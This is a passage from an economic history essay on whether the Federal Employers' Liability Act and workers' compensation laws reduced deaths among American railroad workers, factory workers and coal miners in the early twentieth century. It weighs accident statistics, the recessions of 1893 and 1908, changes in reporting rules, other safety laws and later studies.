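Fewer men and fewer trains would mean fewer deaths, but deaths per worker fell too. According to Aldrich, railroads in booms ran at their limit and hired many new men, who were more likely than experienced ones to get hurt. A recession reverses both, which would lower the death rate. The railway bureau quoted in *Remarkable Decrease in Railroad Fatalities* likewise attributed the improvement almost entirely to the fall in freight traffic. The bureau was friendly to the railroads, which were resisting new safety laws, so it had a motive to play down safety equipment. But the equipment had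 hardly changed. Block signals, which keep trains on the same track apart, protected 26 percent of the line in 1907 and 27 percent in 1909.

Deaths also started falling before the act passed. According to *Railroad Accidents*, a newspaper summary of an ICC bulletin, 199 trainmen died in train accidents in the last three months of 1907, down from 236 in the previous quarter and 294 a year earlier.

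Passenger deaths offer another check, because FELA gave passengers no new rights. Between 1907 and 1908, passenger deaths fell by 41 percent and employee deaths by 40 percent, according to Office of Technology Assessment figures. If the act had made railroads take special care of their workers, employee deaths should have fallen more than passenger deaths. The comparison is imperfect because a few bad wrecks can dominate a year's passenger deaths, and anything that prevents collisions protects everyone on the train. But only about a fifth of employee deaths in the year to June 1909 happened in collisions, derailments and other train accidents. The rest happened in yards, under cars or in falls, where a railroad could have protected its workers without helping passengers.

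Trespasser deaths fit the pattern less well. Trespassers made up more than half of the people killed on the railroads between 1890 and 1909, according to *Prevention of Railroad Accidents* by ICC commissioner McChord (1913). Their deaths fell by only 9 percent between 1907 and 1909, perhaps because a recession puts more unemployed men on the tracks. The number of trains may therefore not be the whole explanation.

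Employee deaths fell by a third in an earlier recession, without any general change in liability. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1923) lists 2,727 deaths in the year to June 1893 and 1,823 in the next, after the panic of 1893. By 1899, with business recovering, the count had risen to 2,210.

The same thing happened after 1908. By 1910 the railroads employed slightly more men than in 1907, and deaths had risen by half from their 1908 low in one series and by 30 percent from their 1909 low in the other. Since 1907 and 1910 were both busy years, comparing them removes much of the effect of the recession. The death rate was 12 percent lower in 1910 than in 1907 in the Office of Technology Assessment figures, and 27 percent lower in the annual figures. This remaining decline could be due to FELA, to other changes in those three years, or to both.

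Progress in the next few years was slow. Aldrich writes that death rates among railroad employees fell steadily after 1910, but the number of deaths kept rising until 1913, when it reached 3,715. That was about a tenth more than in 1910, so the rate was lower in 1913 only if the workforce had grown by more than a tenth. The first big drop came in 1915, when 2,152 workers died, though deaths rose partway back in 1916. This delay doesn't count strongly against FELA, because railroads needed time to learn what the new claims would cost and to replace equipment. But it does mean that the act had no large, lasting effect visible within two or three years.

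### Why injury counts don't help

Injuries rose after FELA, even as deaths fell. McDonald lists 87,644 injured employees in 1907 and 171,417 in 1913. Taken at face value, these figures mean that railroad work became twice as dangerous, and injuries should be better evidence than deaths because they are far more common.

Much of the increase in reported injuries came from a change in the reporting rules. The Accident Reports Act of May 1910 required railroads to report accidents under oath and fined those that didn't. It took effect on July 6, 1910, six days after the end of the ICC's statistical year, so the 1911 figures were the first it affected. In the year to June 1910, under the old rules, injuries rose by 28 percent and deaths by 30 percent, about what one would expect as traffic revived. The following year, injuries rose by another 32 percent, while deaths rose by only 7 percent. McDonald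 thinks railroads had previously failed to record many minor injuries.

The pattern was similar in Britain, where deaths among railway workers fell from 576 in 1901 to 432 in 1908 while recorded injuries rose from 14,678 to 24,181. Recorded injuries rose largely because the authorities had changed the definition of a reportable accident.

The American injury count rose by a further 36 percent between 1911 and 1913, long after the new rules had come in. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributed the growth up to 1916 partly to the expansion of the railroads and partly to more complete recording. FELA itself may have contributed to the recording, because workers who were partly at fault could now collect damages and so had more reason to report minor injuries. Moral hazard may also have added some injuries. The rising count therefore doesn't show whether FELA made the work safer, more dangerous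 or neither. Deaths are a better measure, even though there are fewer of them, because they are much harder to overlook or exaggerate.

### Other safety laws of the same years

FELA was one of a series of railroad safety laws, and several of the others took effect at nearly the same time.

The Hours of Service Act of March 1907 limited train crews to 16 hours of continuous work, followed by at least ten hours of rest. It limited telegraphers and dispatchers in offices that never closed to nine hours of work a day. The act came into force in March 1908, seven weeks before FELA. It could have lowered deaths per worker by reducing fatigue and by reducing the time each man spent near moving trains. Less time near trains would lower the deaths per worker shown in the table even if each hour of work stayed as dangerous as before.

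The Ash Pan Act of 1908 banned locomotives that a worker had to crawl under to empty the ashes. An April 1910 law required ladders, steps and efficient hand brakes on cars. It took effect in July 1911, though McChord notes that the ICC gave railroads between one and five more years to refit most existing cars. In February 1911 Congress introduced federal inspection of locomotive boilers, and in 1915 it extended inspection to the rest of the locomotive.

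Liability for violating safety rules also became stricter in 1908. In *St. Louis, Iron Mountain & Southern Railway v. Taylor*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a railroad whose equipment violated the safety-appliance law could not defend itself by showing that it had taken reasonable care. A railroad that replaced a defective coupler the next year might have been responding to FELA, this ruling, government inspections, or all three.

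Experts disagree about what caused the decline. The Office of Technology Assessment gives the early safety laws much of the credit for the lower death rates of the 1920s, though it includes FELA among those laws. Aldrich thinks the safety rules passed after 1900 had little effect, even together, because they dealt with minor risks. In his view, the higher cost of accidents under FELA and workers' compensation did far more.

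The figures for boilers support Aldrich on that point. McDonald reports that boiler accidents killed 86 people in 1915 and only 12 in 1935. But 86 deaths were only 4 percent of the employees killed in 1915, so even eliminating them would barely have changed the national rate. Aldrich (2007), in *Running Out of Steam*, finds that federal inspection sharply reduced locomotive defects through the 1920s, but at a high cost. The limit on working hours is harder to dismiss, since a tired man can have any kind of accident. Nobody recorded how many deaths it prevented, and McDonald says the effect of any single law is difficult to measure.

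Railroads also invested in safety measures that no law required. The length of line with block signals grew from about 48,700 miles in 1906 to 76,400 in 1911, according to McChord. Higher liability should encourage this kind of spending, but railroads could also have wanted to run more trains on the same track or to head off a compulsory signal law. The ICC had asked for such a law in 1903, and members of Congress had introduced a bill in every session since the winter of 1905. Even with the extra signals, collisions and derailments killed 4,163 people between 1907 and 1911.

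### Couplers and brakes before FELA

The strongest evidence that a law saved railroad workers' lives concerns the Safety Appliance Act of 1893, passed fifteen years before FELA. The act dealt with two of the most dangerous jobs on a freight train. *The impact of early safety legislation* (Hersch and Netter, 1990) uses the act as its test case.

Coupling and braking were both dangerous jobs for trainmen. With the old link-and-pin coupler, a man stood between two cars as they came together, guided an iron link into its socket and dropped in a pin to hold it. To brake a train, men walked along the roofs of moving cars and turned a hand brake on each. McDonald reports from ICC records that in 1893 one trainman in nine was injured and one in 115 died, and that coupling accounted for 44 percent of casualties.

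Safer equipment already existed. Ely Janney had developed a coupler that closed automatically on impact, and in about 1887 George Westinghouse adapted his air brake to long freight trains. Aldrich notes that railroads began installing both after 1888, because they raised productivity as well as safety. But cars passed constantly from one railroad to another, and an automatic coupler was of limited use unless the next car had a compatible one, so the industry needed a common standard. Some states had tried to solve the problem by requiring automatic couplers, but McChord says that this made matters worse, because different states ended up with different types. Higher damages might have done little better, because a railroad that equipped all its own cars would still have had its men coupling other companies' cars by hand.

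The 1893 act required automatic couplers, enough power brakes for the engineer to control the train, and handholds on cars. The deadline for couplers and brakes was January 1898, but the ICC extended it twice, to August 1900. Railroads faced a fine of $100 for each violation. Under the act, a worker injured by unlawful equipment had not assumed the risk, even if he knew about the equipment and stayed on the job. So liability changed slightly before FELA, for one kind of accident. In most states, railroads could still use the fellow-servant rule and contributory negligence as defenses.

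Coupling deaths fell from 310 in 1893 to 141 in 1902, although the number of trainmen grew by a quarter. The death rate from coupling fell from 1.73 to 0.63 per thousand trainmen, and the injury rate fell from 49 to 11. Part of the early improvement came from the depression that followed the panic of 1893, since the death rate had already dropped to 1.13 in 1894, when most cars still had the old couplers. But from 1894 to 1902, while business was recovering, the death rate still fell by 45 percent and the injury rate by 69 percent.

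In Aldrich's figures, deaths from coupling and braking, the two hazards that the act addressed, fell from 3.6 per thousand American trainmen in 1895 to 2.8 in 1901. Deaths from all other causes rose from 2.8 per thousand to 4.5. A recession or a general increase in caution would have affected every kind of accident, so the new equipment is by far the most likely explanation for the decline in coupling and braking deaths.

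British figures support the same conclusion. Coupling accidents killed about 0.94 per thousand British trainmen in 1889 and 0.74 in 1901, a fall of a fifth. The American rate was nearly twice as high in 1889 and fell by more than half, to 0.78 in 1901. American railroads had almost caught up on coupling, but they were still much more dangerous overall, with 7.35 deaths per thousand trainmen from all causes in 1901, compared with 2.21 in Britain. Aldrich attributes the difference to long distances, thin traffic and high wages. American railroads carried mostly freight, which was more dangerous to handle than passenger traffic, and they economised on track and signals.

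The British record is less informative about liability. The death rate of British trainmen from all causes fell by almost half between 1889 and 1901, while the American rate fell by only 14 percent. Half of the British improvement had already happened by 1895, and British railways became liable under a no-fault compensation law only in 1897.

The gains from the couplers also depended on enforcement. The ICC appointed its first equipment inspector in 1899 and had 31 inspectors by 1913. In 1904 they found defects in 312 of every thousand cars they examined, and in 1911 in only 45. Coupling accidents killed 209 employees in 1911, compared with 433 in 1893, even though the railroads carried nearly three times as much freight over the same distance. (These totals from McChord are higher than the earlier ones because they include workers other than trainmen.)

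### How large an effect the national figures could hide

The Safety Appliance Act changed two tasks and left the others much as they were, so the others show roughly what would have happened without it. FELA took effect on every interstate railroad on the same day and affected every kind of accident in which a railroad might have been negligent, so the national totals contain no comparison group of workers who did the same jobs under the old rules.

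Without such a group, the effect of a change in the law is hard to distinguish from the business cycle unless it is very large. In the previous section's simplified railroad, the higher cost of a death reduced deaths by a quarter under strict liability. The same reduction on the railroads of 1907 would have meant roughly a thousand fewer deaths a year. Yet employee deaths fell by more than a quarter after the panic of 1893, and by about 40 percent between 1907 and 1909, largely because business was bad. The national figures are therefore consistent with FELA having saved hundreds of lives a year or none.

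Comparing states is a better test. If the act made railroads safer, deaths should have fallen less in states that had reformed early, such as Georgia and Kansas, than in states that still had all three defences. Statistical studies can make this comparison if they also account for traffic and for the safety laws that applied everywhere.

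## Statistical studies and company histories of the railroads

Because national death rates can't separate the effect of FELA from that of the recession, the most useful studies compare groups of workers whom the law affected differently. *Wage and Injury Response to Shifts in Workplace Liability* (Butler and Worrall, 2008) does this for New Jersey railroads. As the companies became more liable, accident rates fell in three groups of outdoor workers but rose among craft workers, who worked indoors in the shops.

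The study divides the years into three periods. From 1900 to 1908 the old liability rules applied. From 1909 to 1911 FELA was the only change, and it affected only some workers. From 1912 to 1916 New Jersey's workers' compensation law also applied. The fall in outdoor accidents is more convincing because the first period includes 1908, a recession year with few deaths, which lowers the earlier average and makes a later improvement harder to find.

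### Why the shops were different

FELA probably protected the outdoor workers better, because it covered only work in interstate commerce. A brakeman on a train from New Jersey to Pennsylvania clearly qualified, but a machinist in a New Jersey shop might not. If few shop workers could use the act, they are a rough comparison group, and the fall in accidents among outdoor workers looks more like an effect of FELA. Weak coverage would explain why accidents in the shops didn't fall, but not why they rose.

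The compensation law could explain the rise. Under New Jersey's 1911 law, a widow with children received 45 percent of her husband's wage for up to 300 weeks (Fishback and Kantor 2000, *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation*). For a man on the average national wage of $14.83 a week, this was worth about $1,840, close to what Aldrich thinks a death cost under FELA. The law also paid injured workers who were off work for longer than a short waiting period. That gave shop workers a new reason to report injuries, and Fishback and Kantor note that reports of nonfatal accidents rose enormously when states introduced compensation. Moral hazard may also have added some real injuries.

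Better reporting would also have raised the recorded accident rates of the outdoor workers, and the stricter federal reporting rules of 1910 may have done the same. The workers' recorded rates fell anyway, so the true improvement was probably larger than the recorded one.

Fishback and Kantor's general explanation of which industries became safer doesn't fit the shops. They argue that liability reduced accidents where employers could prevent them cheaply, by guarding machines and watching workers. A foreman could do both more easily in a shop than in a freight yard at night, so by this argument the shops should have improved most.

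Safety laws could also have produced the split on their own. The new federal rules on working hours, ash pans, ladders and hand brakes protected men who worked on or around trains but did little for shop workers. Aldrich thinks the rules' combined effect was small. If he is right, FELA could account for more of the fall in accidents. On balance, the New Jersey results make it more likely than not that FELA reduced accidents among outdoor workers, but they cover only one state and four occupational groups.

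### Buffum's estimate and the date of the law

David Buffum (1992) also found that the federal law reduced railroad accident rates. Fishback and Kantor, whose summary is the usual source for this result, date the law to 1906, but the Supreme Court struck down the first act, passed that year. The date may be an error in the summary, or Buffum may have treated the law as in force from 1906.

If he counted 1906 as the first year under the new law, his estimate is probably too low. According to the federal accident bulletins, deaths averaged 2.50 per thousand workers in 1902–05 and 2.22 in 1906–10, a fall of 11 percent. Moving the dividing line to 1908 gives 2.54 for 1902–07 and 1.96 for 1908–10, a fall of 23 percent. The earlier date treats 1906 and 1907 as years under the new law, when business was booming, death rates were high and the railroads were still contesting the first act. Some companies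 may have taken extra care in those years in case they lost in court, but no such effect is visible in the figures.

Neither percentage measures FELA's effect, because both include the recession of 1908. The two extra years would matter less in a study covering several decades, but its estimate of FELA's effect could easily include the effects of everything else that made railroads safer after 1910.

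Buffum found that employers' liability laws raised the death rate in coal mining, so his finding that liability made railroad work safer isn't simply what his methods always produce. Fishback and Kantor suggest that railroads, unlike mine owners, could prevent many accidents by improving their machinery. That seems right for couplers and brakes, but less obviously right for supervision, since a brakeman on a moving freight train was about as far from his boss as a miner was.

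### What pay for risk can show

Workers in dangerous jobs often earn a risk premium, extra pay for the chance of being hurt. In *Institutional Change, Compensating Differentials, and Accident Risk in American Railroading*, Kim and Fishback (1993) studied these premiums on the railroads from 1892 to 1945, when they declined. Theory predicts such a decline when employers pay more after an accident, but the decline isn't evidence that the work became safer.

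The simplified railroad from the section on theory shows why. When its payment for a death rose from $200 to $2,000, the premium fell from $26 to $20 a year, even though the work was just as dangerous. If the death rate then fell from one in 300 to one in 400, the premium would fall again, to $15. Of the $11 drop, $6 would come from the higher payments and $5 from safer work.

Dividing the premium by the risk removes the effect of improved safety. In the example, the result is $7,800 per expected death before the change and $6,000 afterwards, whether or not the railroad became safer. A fall in this figure therefore suggests that workers expected more money after an accident. The fall could also have other causes, such as unions or national wage scales that made pay more uniform between safe and dangerous railroads.

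The companies may have recovered some of the cost of FELA through lower wages. Butler and Worrall found that wages in all four New Jersey groups shifted as their model of risk and pay predicted. Fishback and Kantor found that nonunion workers in other industries paid for part of their new compensation benefits through lower wages, while union members largely avoided this. Many train crews belonged to strong unions, so the railroads may have struggled to pass the cost on to them.

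### Claims costs and the first safety campaigns

The higher cost of deaths was still a small part of what railroads spent on labour. At $200 each, the 3,382 employee deaths in the year to June 1910 would have cost the industry about $680,000, or 40 cents per worker. At $2,000 each, they would have cost $6.8 million, or $4 per worker, which is less than 1 percent of a typical worker's pay, not counting payments for injuries. A manager deciding whether to buy a precaution should look at the saving on each accident rather than the total, but could easily overlook the saving when the total is so small.

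Claim agents, who settled injury claims for the railroads, were the people least likely to overlook the cost of injuries. Their association published Richards (1906), *Railroad Accidents, Their Cause and Prevention*. Ralph Richards, the claim agent of the Chicago & North Western Railway, complained of an "immense and increasing financial drain" two years before FELA. He wanted an expert to investigate every accident, however slight, and report to the chief operating officer, bypassing any official who might be at fault. He also thought that closer supervision on busy lines would pay for itself many times over.

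The book shows that a claim agent's view of accidents closely followed the law. More than half of the people killed were trespassers or others to whom the company usually owed nothing, and Richards called this fortunate for the companies' treasuries as well as their reputations. He began his list of preventable accidents with injuries to passengers, to whom the railroads owed the strictest care. He blamed most accidents on careless employees and trusted the men more than any safety appliance to prevent them. So the idea that preventing accidents saves money on claims is older than FELA, but before 1908 protecting employees saved the railroads little.

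In 1910 the management of the Chicago & North Western sent Richards to speak to its operating men. His speech, published as Richards (1910), *Conservation of Men*, reports that 78 of the company's employees died in the year to June 1909 and 107 in the following year. Recorded injuries rose by 28 percent. The year to June 1910 was the second full year of FELA, and deaths rose slightly faster at this company than nationally. The act had not yet made the railroad safer, though traffic was recovering at the time.

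Richards told the men that safety was not a question of money. This is weak evidence about the company's motives, because railroad workers would hardly have responded to an appeal to save their employer damages. The company's choice of Richards, its claim agent, to make the speech may be stronger evidence. He asked every man to act as his own "committee of safety" and to correct younger colleagues who took risks. He said that division officers were as much to blame for the accidents as the men, although he thought only the men could stop them.

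He added that the public would eventually pay for accidents through higher charges. Railroads can often pass on a cost they all bear. But a railroad with fewer accidents than its competitors would still keep the savings, so higher charges would not have removed the incentive to prevent accidents.

### Accident costs or the threat of regulation

Aldrich argues that the rise in accident costs under FELA and workers' compensation started the modern interest in workplace safety. Large firms, including railroads, set up safety departments run by engineers, as well as joint committees of workers and managers. They looked for hidden dangers, and in 1913 companies founded the National Safety Council to share what they learned. The timing fits his argument, since FELA passed in 1908, Richards gave his speech in 1910, and state compensation laws began to spread in 1911.

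In the same years, train workers' unions, impressed by the 1893 law on couplers and brakes, also campaigned for more laws like it. Journalists wrote about railroad accidents, and the government published the casualty figures. A railroad that started a safety campaign could therefore hope to avoid new regulations and bad publicity as well as damages. Fewer accidents also meant less disruption. Richards estimated that the Chicago & North Western lost more than 86,000 working days to injuries in a year, even counting only ten days per injury. He warned that the inexperienced men who replaced the injured made the work slower and more dangerous for everyone else.

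British experience supports the explanation based on regulation. Esbester's *No Good Reason for the Government to Interfere* describes the "Safety First" campaign that British railways launched in 1913 as an attempt to prevent threatened legislation. British railways had been liable under a no-fault compensation law since 1897, so if liability alone were enough to start such campaigns, we would expect theirs to have started much earlier. The British case doesn't refute Aldrich, because American railroads' liability had only just increased, but it shows that a railroad could have another sufficient reason to act.

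In his 1997 book *Safety First*, Aldrich credits government regulation and publicity as well as costs. He puts a new belief that managers as well as workers were responsible for accidents at the centre of the change. This makes it difficult to say how much safety work FELA produced by itself. Higher accident costs could have encouraged managers to accept that responsibility, but so could a union campaign or embarrassing statistics. Most plausibly, liability and the threat of regulation reinforced each other, since both made an accident more expensive for the company.

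Some railroad workers thought the campaigns avoided the expensive problems. In *Safety First*, an article in a socialist magazine, Fullstroke (1915) complained that very long freight trains had repeatedly wrecked just before or after fast passenger trains went by. He asked what the slogan did about a practice that could bury a whole passenger train. He was not a neutral observer, but his complaint is consistent with the economic model. At $2,000 a death, a railroad should buy cheap precautions, such as committees, warnings and guards on machines. It should not give up a profitable way of running trains unless doing so saves more in damages and wreckage than it costs.

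### Later comparisons with no-fault compensation

Congress nearly replaced FELA within four years of passing it. In 1912 the House and the Senate each passed a bill to give railroad workers no-fault compensation, but they failed to agree on a single version. Later attempts also failed, mostly because the railroad unions opposed them. Railroads therefore remained under a negligence law while most other American employers moved to no-fault compensation, so the two systems can be compared.

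At the request of a congressional committee, a panel of fifteen experts, including Butler, made that comparison in the Transportation Research Board's *Compensating Injured Railroad Workers Under the Federal Employers' Liability Act* (1994). The panel estimated that non-medical payments for comparable injuries were two to four times higher under FELA than they would have been under state workers' compensation. The unions argued that these large awards made railroads more careful. The panel found "no clear empirical evidence" that FELA was better for safety, and it thought both systems probably cost employers enough to give them a reason to prevent accidents.

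This is consistent with the studies of 1908. Raising the cost of a death from $200 to $2,000 could have made many cheap precautions worthwhile. By the 1990s, state compensation might already have been enough to pay for most of them, so paying workers two to four times as much would have added little safety. Railroads also had other reasons to avoid accidents. Their managers pointed out that a derailment destroys equipment and freight.

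The two systems had also become more alike. The courts had made negligence much easier to prove, and railroads settled about 70 percent of claims without the worker suing or hiring a lawyer. Few injured workers received nothing. In practice FELA had moved some way towards strict liability with full damages, though a worker's own carelessness could still reduce his payment. The comparison is therefore better evidence about the effect of high versus low payments than about the effect of negligence versus no-fault rules.

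Comparing railroads with other industries doesn't settle the question either. Between 1981 and 1990, railroads recorded 8.0 injuries and illnesses a year per 100 full-time workers, compared with 13.8 in trucking and 8.2 in private industry as a whole. For cases serious enough to cause a lost workday, the railroad rate was 5.6, lower than trucking's 8.3 but higher than the private-sector average of 3.8. Differences in the work could explain all of these gaps. The railroad figures were also unreliable. The General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, checked 156 injuries at five railroads and found that they had caused 8,023 lost workdays, while the companies had reported only 2,176.

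FELA may make some hazards harder to find. An investigation can produce evidence that the railroad or the worker was negligent, so both have a reason to withhold information. No-fault compensation removes much of that reason. But FELA gives workers more reason to be careful than no-fault compensation does, because their own negligence reduces what they receive. The panel thought both effects were plausible but had no data on the size of either.

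Railroad injury rates can depend heavily on things other than the law. From 1987 to 1991, Burlington Northern recorded 10.9 injuries a year per 100 workers and Norfolk Southern recorded 4.9, although both were under FELA. Safety also improved while the statute stayed the same. Employee deaths in 1991 were less than a third of the 1978 figure. Recorded injuries fell from over 58,000 in 1976 to about 20,000 in 1991, partly because the railroads employed fewer people, but the injury rate also fell by more than a third.

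Railroad managers attributed the improvement to the investment that followed partial deregulation in 1980. Aldrich largely agrees in Hagley's *Back on Track American Railroad Accidents and Safety 1965-2015*, an interview about his later book. He credits deregulation and federal safety regulation, which together gave railroads a reason to fix poor track and other hazards and enough money to do it. Liability can make a precaution worth buying, but a railroad short of money may still put it off.

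Replacing FELA would probably save the railroads money. In 1991 FELA cost them an estimated $1.2 billion, about 4.5 percent of their freight revenue. The industry's own association put administrative and legal costs at $288 million. In 1986 the General Accounting Office estimated that Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, paid $2.7 million more a year under FELA than it would under a state compensation system with generous benefits, and $14.4 million more than under one with low benefits.

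Most of the savings would have to come from paying injured workers less or from spending less on disputes. The panel expected workers who lost benefits to ask for higher wages or other benefits, which would reduce the railroads' savings. Its instructions did not allow it to recommend a change in the law. Its members agreed that the companies and unions should negotiate any reform, and they thought the most promising changes were settling claims faster and with less litigation, since both sides would gain.

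## The same reforms in mines and factories

Forty-three states adopted workers' compensation between 1911 and 1921, and many had already passed employers' liability laws. Because the states acted in different years, economists can compare those that had changed their rules with those that had not. Deaths from machinery, most of which happened at work, fell under the new laws, but deaths in coal mines rose.

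Accidents became more expensive for employers in both industries. Fishback and Kantor estimate that injured workers in Wisconsin received about 25 cents for every $100 of payroll in 1906, under negligence rules, and 82 cents in 1913, under workers' compensation. At the Stonega Coke and Coal Company, a Virginia mining firm, the figure rose from 97 cents in 1916–18 to $1.70 in 1919–23.

Employers' costs probably rose less steeply than these benefits. According to Fishback and Kantor (2000, *Appendixes*), less than half of what Wisconsin employers spent on accidents in 1906 reached the workers. Under workers' compensation, insurance cost employers about 1.67 times the expected benefits. On these figures, an insured Wisconsin employer's cost rose from about 54 cents to $1.37 per $100 of payroll, or about two and a half times as much.

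### Deaths from machinery

The main evidence on factories comes from the economist James Chelius (1976), whose results Fishback and Kantor summarise. He studied 26 states from 1900 to 1940, using death certificates with uniform definitions of causes of death. He counted deaths from machinery other than motor vehicles, 87 percent of which happened in workplaces, and divided them by each state's labour force. He compared each state's rate with the national rate for the same year to remove the effects of anything that affected all states alike, such as a recession or better medical care. After he accounted for state safety regulations, the death rate was lower under both employers' liability laws and workers' compensation.

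The labour force is a poor measure of how many people worked near machines, since it includes clerks and farmhands. If a state's factories were installing machines unusually fast, the state would seem to be getting more dangerous even if each machine was as safe as before. Fishback and Kantor think this error could outweigh the true differences in risk.

The measure is also narrow, because machinery caused only about 16 percent of deaths (presumably deaths at work). Machine accidents were also among the easiest for an employer to prevent. Chelius's result is therefore good evidence about machine guards, but it doesn't show that factory work as a whole became safer.

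David Buffum (1992) reanalysed the same deaths with more control variables, including spending on safety inspection and the shares of workers in unions and in large firms. When he otherwise followed Chelius's method, he found the same reduction. In other versions, the reduction under workers' compensation was smaller, and he could not rule out that the laws had no effect. He also analysed the industrial deaths that the states had reported, which rose under workers' compensation. Fishback and Kantor attribute much of that rise to better reporting, because the states' reporting rules varied and may have changed over time. Death certificates are the better source, so a reduction in machinery deaths seems more likely than not, but its size is uncertain.

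People working on safety at the time had no better figures. Lewis DeBlois, who directed safety engineering for an association of insurers, took up the question in *Has the Industrial Accident Rate Declined Since 1913?* and concluded that federal and state statistics were too poor to give a satisfactory answer.

Aldrich reports that deaths in the steel industry fell from 0.40 per million hours worked in 1910–13 to 0.13 in 1937–39, and injuries fell from 44.1 to 11.7. Injury rates in manufacturing as a whole fell by 38 percent between 1926 and 1939. But nearly every state had workers' compensation by 1926, so this later improvement can't be an immediate effect of its introduction. Aldrich also credits lower staff turnover, which left fewer inexperienced workers, and electrification, which improved lighting and removed some of the dangerous equipment that carried power to the machines.

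Studies of later decades suggest that deaths and lesser injuries respond differently to compensation. *The Control of Industrial Accidents* (Chelius 1974) analyzed 1967 data from 2,627 factories in 13 states and found higher injury rates where the law made employers pay more of the cost. Chelius thought extra reporting was an unlikely explanation, because the injury figures came from a separate survey rather than compensation claims. He could not tell whether less careful workers were the cause. *Workplace Safety Laws and Injury Rates* (Smitha and colleagues) lists several other studies that found more injuries where benefits were higher.

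The result for deaths is the opposite. *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation*, using 1982 data, estimates that the fatal accident rate would be over 20 percent higher without workers' compensation. A death costs an employer far more than a sprain, and moral hazard is weakest for deadly risks. This makes the rise in coal mining deaths surprising.

### Deaths in coal mines

Price Fishback (1987, 1992) studied the 23 leading coal states from 1903 to 1930. In the later version of his analysis, the death rate was 20 percent higher under an employers' liability law and 28 percent higher under workers' compensation than under the old rules. The 20 percent increase meant one more death a year for every 965 miners. He accounted for state mining regulations, the price of coal, the use of cutting machines, the number of days the mines operated, and strikes. Buffum independently built a slightly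 different sample and found increases of 25 percent under employers' liability laws and 19 percent under workers' compensation.

These figures are more reliable than the machinery figures in that Fishback could measure how long miners were exposed to danger, because two federal agencies collected statistics on coal mines, including the number of miners and their hours and days of work. The comparison between states is strongest for the years when some had workers' compensation and others did not. West Virginia's law took effect in 1913, Pennsylvania's in 1916 and Alabama's in 1920. After that, few coal states without workers' compensation were left for comparison.

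In a 1987 analysis, Fishback also separated compensation laws by type of insurance. Deaths were 23 percent higher where the state ran the only insurance fund and 20 percent higher where state and private insurers competed. Where all insurance was private, the increase was smaller and could have been due to chance. Private insurers may have matched premiums to risk more closely, although the states could have differed in other ways.

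### Why a mine differs from a factory

Fishback and Kantor attribute the contrast to what it cost employers to prevent accidents. In American mines, each man or small team dug coal in a separate room, leaving pillars of coal and setting timber props to hold up the roof. The company paid by the ton, so a miner who stopped to set new props before he finished loading a car was less likely to be hurt by a falling roof but earned less that day.

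Under the old rules, a miner hurt in this way would probably receive little or nothing, because the company could plead contributory negligence. Workers' compensation paid him regardless, so he could work faster and earn more, knowing he would receive something if he was hurt. This moral hazard can raise deaths even though a dead man collects nothing, because the miner doesn't know beforehand how bad an accident will be. Roof falls caused everything from bruises to crushed limbs and deaths, and only one mining accident in fifty to a hundred was fatal.

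The company now had more reason to prevent roof falls, but it could do so only by constantly checking that the men were setting their props. A mine foreman might spend a whole day walking between the rooms of sixty men, while a factory foreman could see sixty men in two hours or watch the whole floor from a catwalk. A factory could also put a guard on a blade once and protect everyone who used the machine, whereas a mine roof changed as the men dug.

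Stonega's figures suggest that paying claims was cheaper than supervising miners more closely. At $1.70 per $100 of payroll, compensation for sixty miners came to about one miner's annual pay, or 1.7 times that with an insurer's usual costs added. An extra foreman earning a miner's wage would have had to prevent well over half of the sixty men's accidents to cover his pay.

Insurers and state funds inspected mines or reviewed their accident records, and charged safer mines less. Mine owners set up first-aid teams and gave more safety training, which lowered their premiums. Fishback and Kantor conclude that these efforts were either cosmetic or too weak to offset the extra risks miners took.

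They also argue that the miners were no worse off, because they had chosen to trade safety for higher earnings. This argument is plausible for a man who understood the danger in his own room and preferred the money. It is less convincing if miners underestimated the risk, and it leaves out the families, who bore most of the loss when a miner died.

### Other explanations for the coal deaths

The explanation is sensible, but the size of the effect is puzzling. Stonega's payments rose by 73 cents for every $100 its men earned, so the new law relieved a miner of expected accident losses worth less than 1 percent of his pay. That seems too little to raise deaths by a fifth or more. But Virginia's law was one of the least generous, and the incentive was stronger in other states.

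Employers' liability laws are a bigger problem for the idea that deaths rose because of moral hazard among careless miners. By 1906 almost none of the ones covering railroads had changed the rule of contributory negligence. If the laws covering mines were similar, a careless miner could still lose his whole claim, so he had little new reason to take risks. Yet Fishback found that deaths rose almost as much under these laws as under workers' compensation, and Buffum found that they rose more.

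One possible explanation is that danger was already rising where legislatures passed the laws. *The Adoption of Workers' Compensation in the United States 1900-1930* (Fishback and Kantor 1996) shows accident risk rising during the 1900s, when states passed a series of employers' liability laws. In Aldrich's figures, the death rate in soft-coal mining was rising even earlier, from 2.52 per thousand workers in 1890–94 to 3.53 in 1900–04, while the British rate fell from 1.61 to 1.28. If legislatures acted where deaths were rising fastest, a statistical comparison would make the laws appear to have caused the deaths that prompted them.

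Fishback's control variables would remove some of this bias, but probably not all. The estimates for workers' compensation are less exposed to it, because almost every state adopted workers' compensation within a decade and for all industries together. The same bias would affect the factory results in the opposite direction. If states passed laws because machinery deaths were rising, Chelius would have underestimated how much the laws reduced those deaths.

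Better reporting is another possible cause, and it certainly inflated the injury figures. At Stonega, serious accidents per million tons of coal rose from 29 to 61 after workers' compensation began, and slight ones rose from 111 to 232, but the death rate per ton stayed about the same. In Ohio's factories, reported serious injuries rose from 795 in 1910 to 7,344 in 1912, while reported deaths rose only from 163 to 195. Fishback and Kantor therefore treat the reporting of deaths as nearly unchanged.

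That may be too generous, since 195 is 20 percent more than 163, as large an increase as Fishback found for coal under employers' liability laws. Ohio had tightened its reporting rules in 1910, so some of the increase may reflect better recording. Still, a death in a coal mine was hard to hide. Iowa's mines reported an average of 35 deaths a year in 1906–10 and 33 a year under workers' compensation in 1912–14. If reporting of deaths had improved sharply, the second figure should have been much higher.

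The flat figures at Stonega and in Iowa also count somewhat against the claim that compensation made mines more dangerous. But they cover only one company and one small coal state, and unlike Fishback's analysis, they don't account for changes in hours or methods. The evidence that coal deaths were higher under the new laws is fairly good, because two researchers found this in separately constructed samples, but there is weaker evidence that miners' carelessness was the reason.

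### British coal mines

Britain changed the liability rules for its mines twice. The TUC's *Compensation for injuries*, a history by the British trade union federation, explains that the Employers' Liability Act of 1880 gave injured workers a general right to claim damages but let employers keep much of the defence of "common employment", the British name for the fellow-servant rule. The *Workmen's Compensation Act 1897* required employers in the industries it covered to pay for accidents "arising out of and in the course of the employment", without proof of fault.

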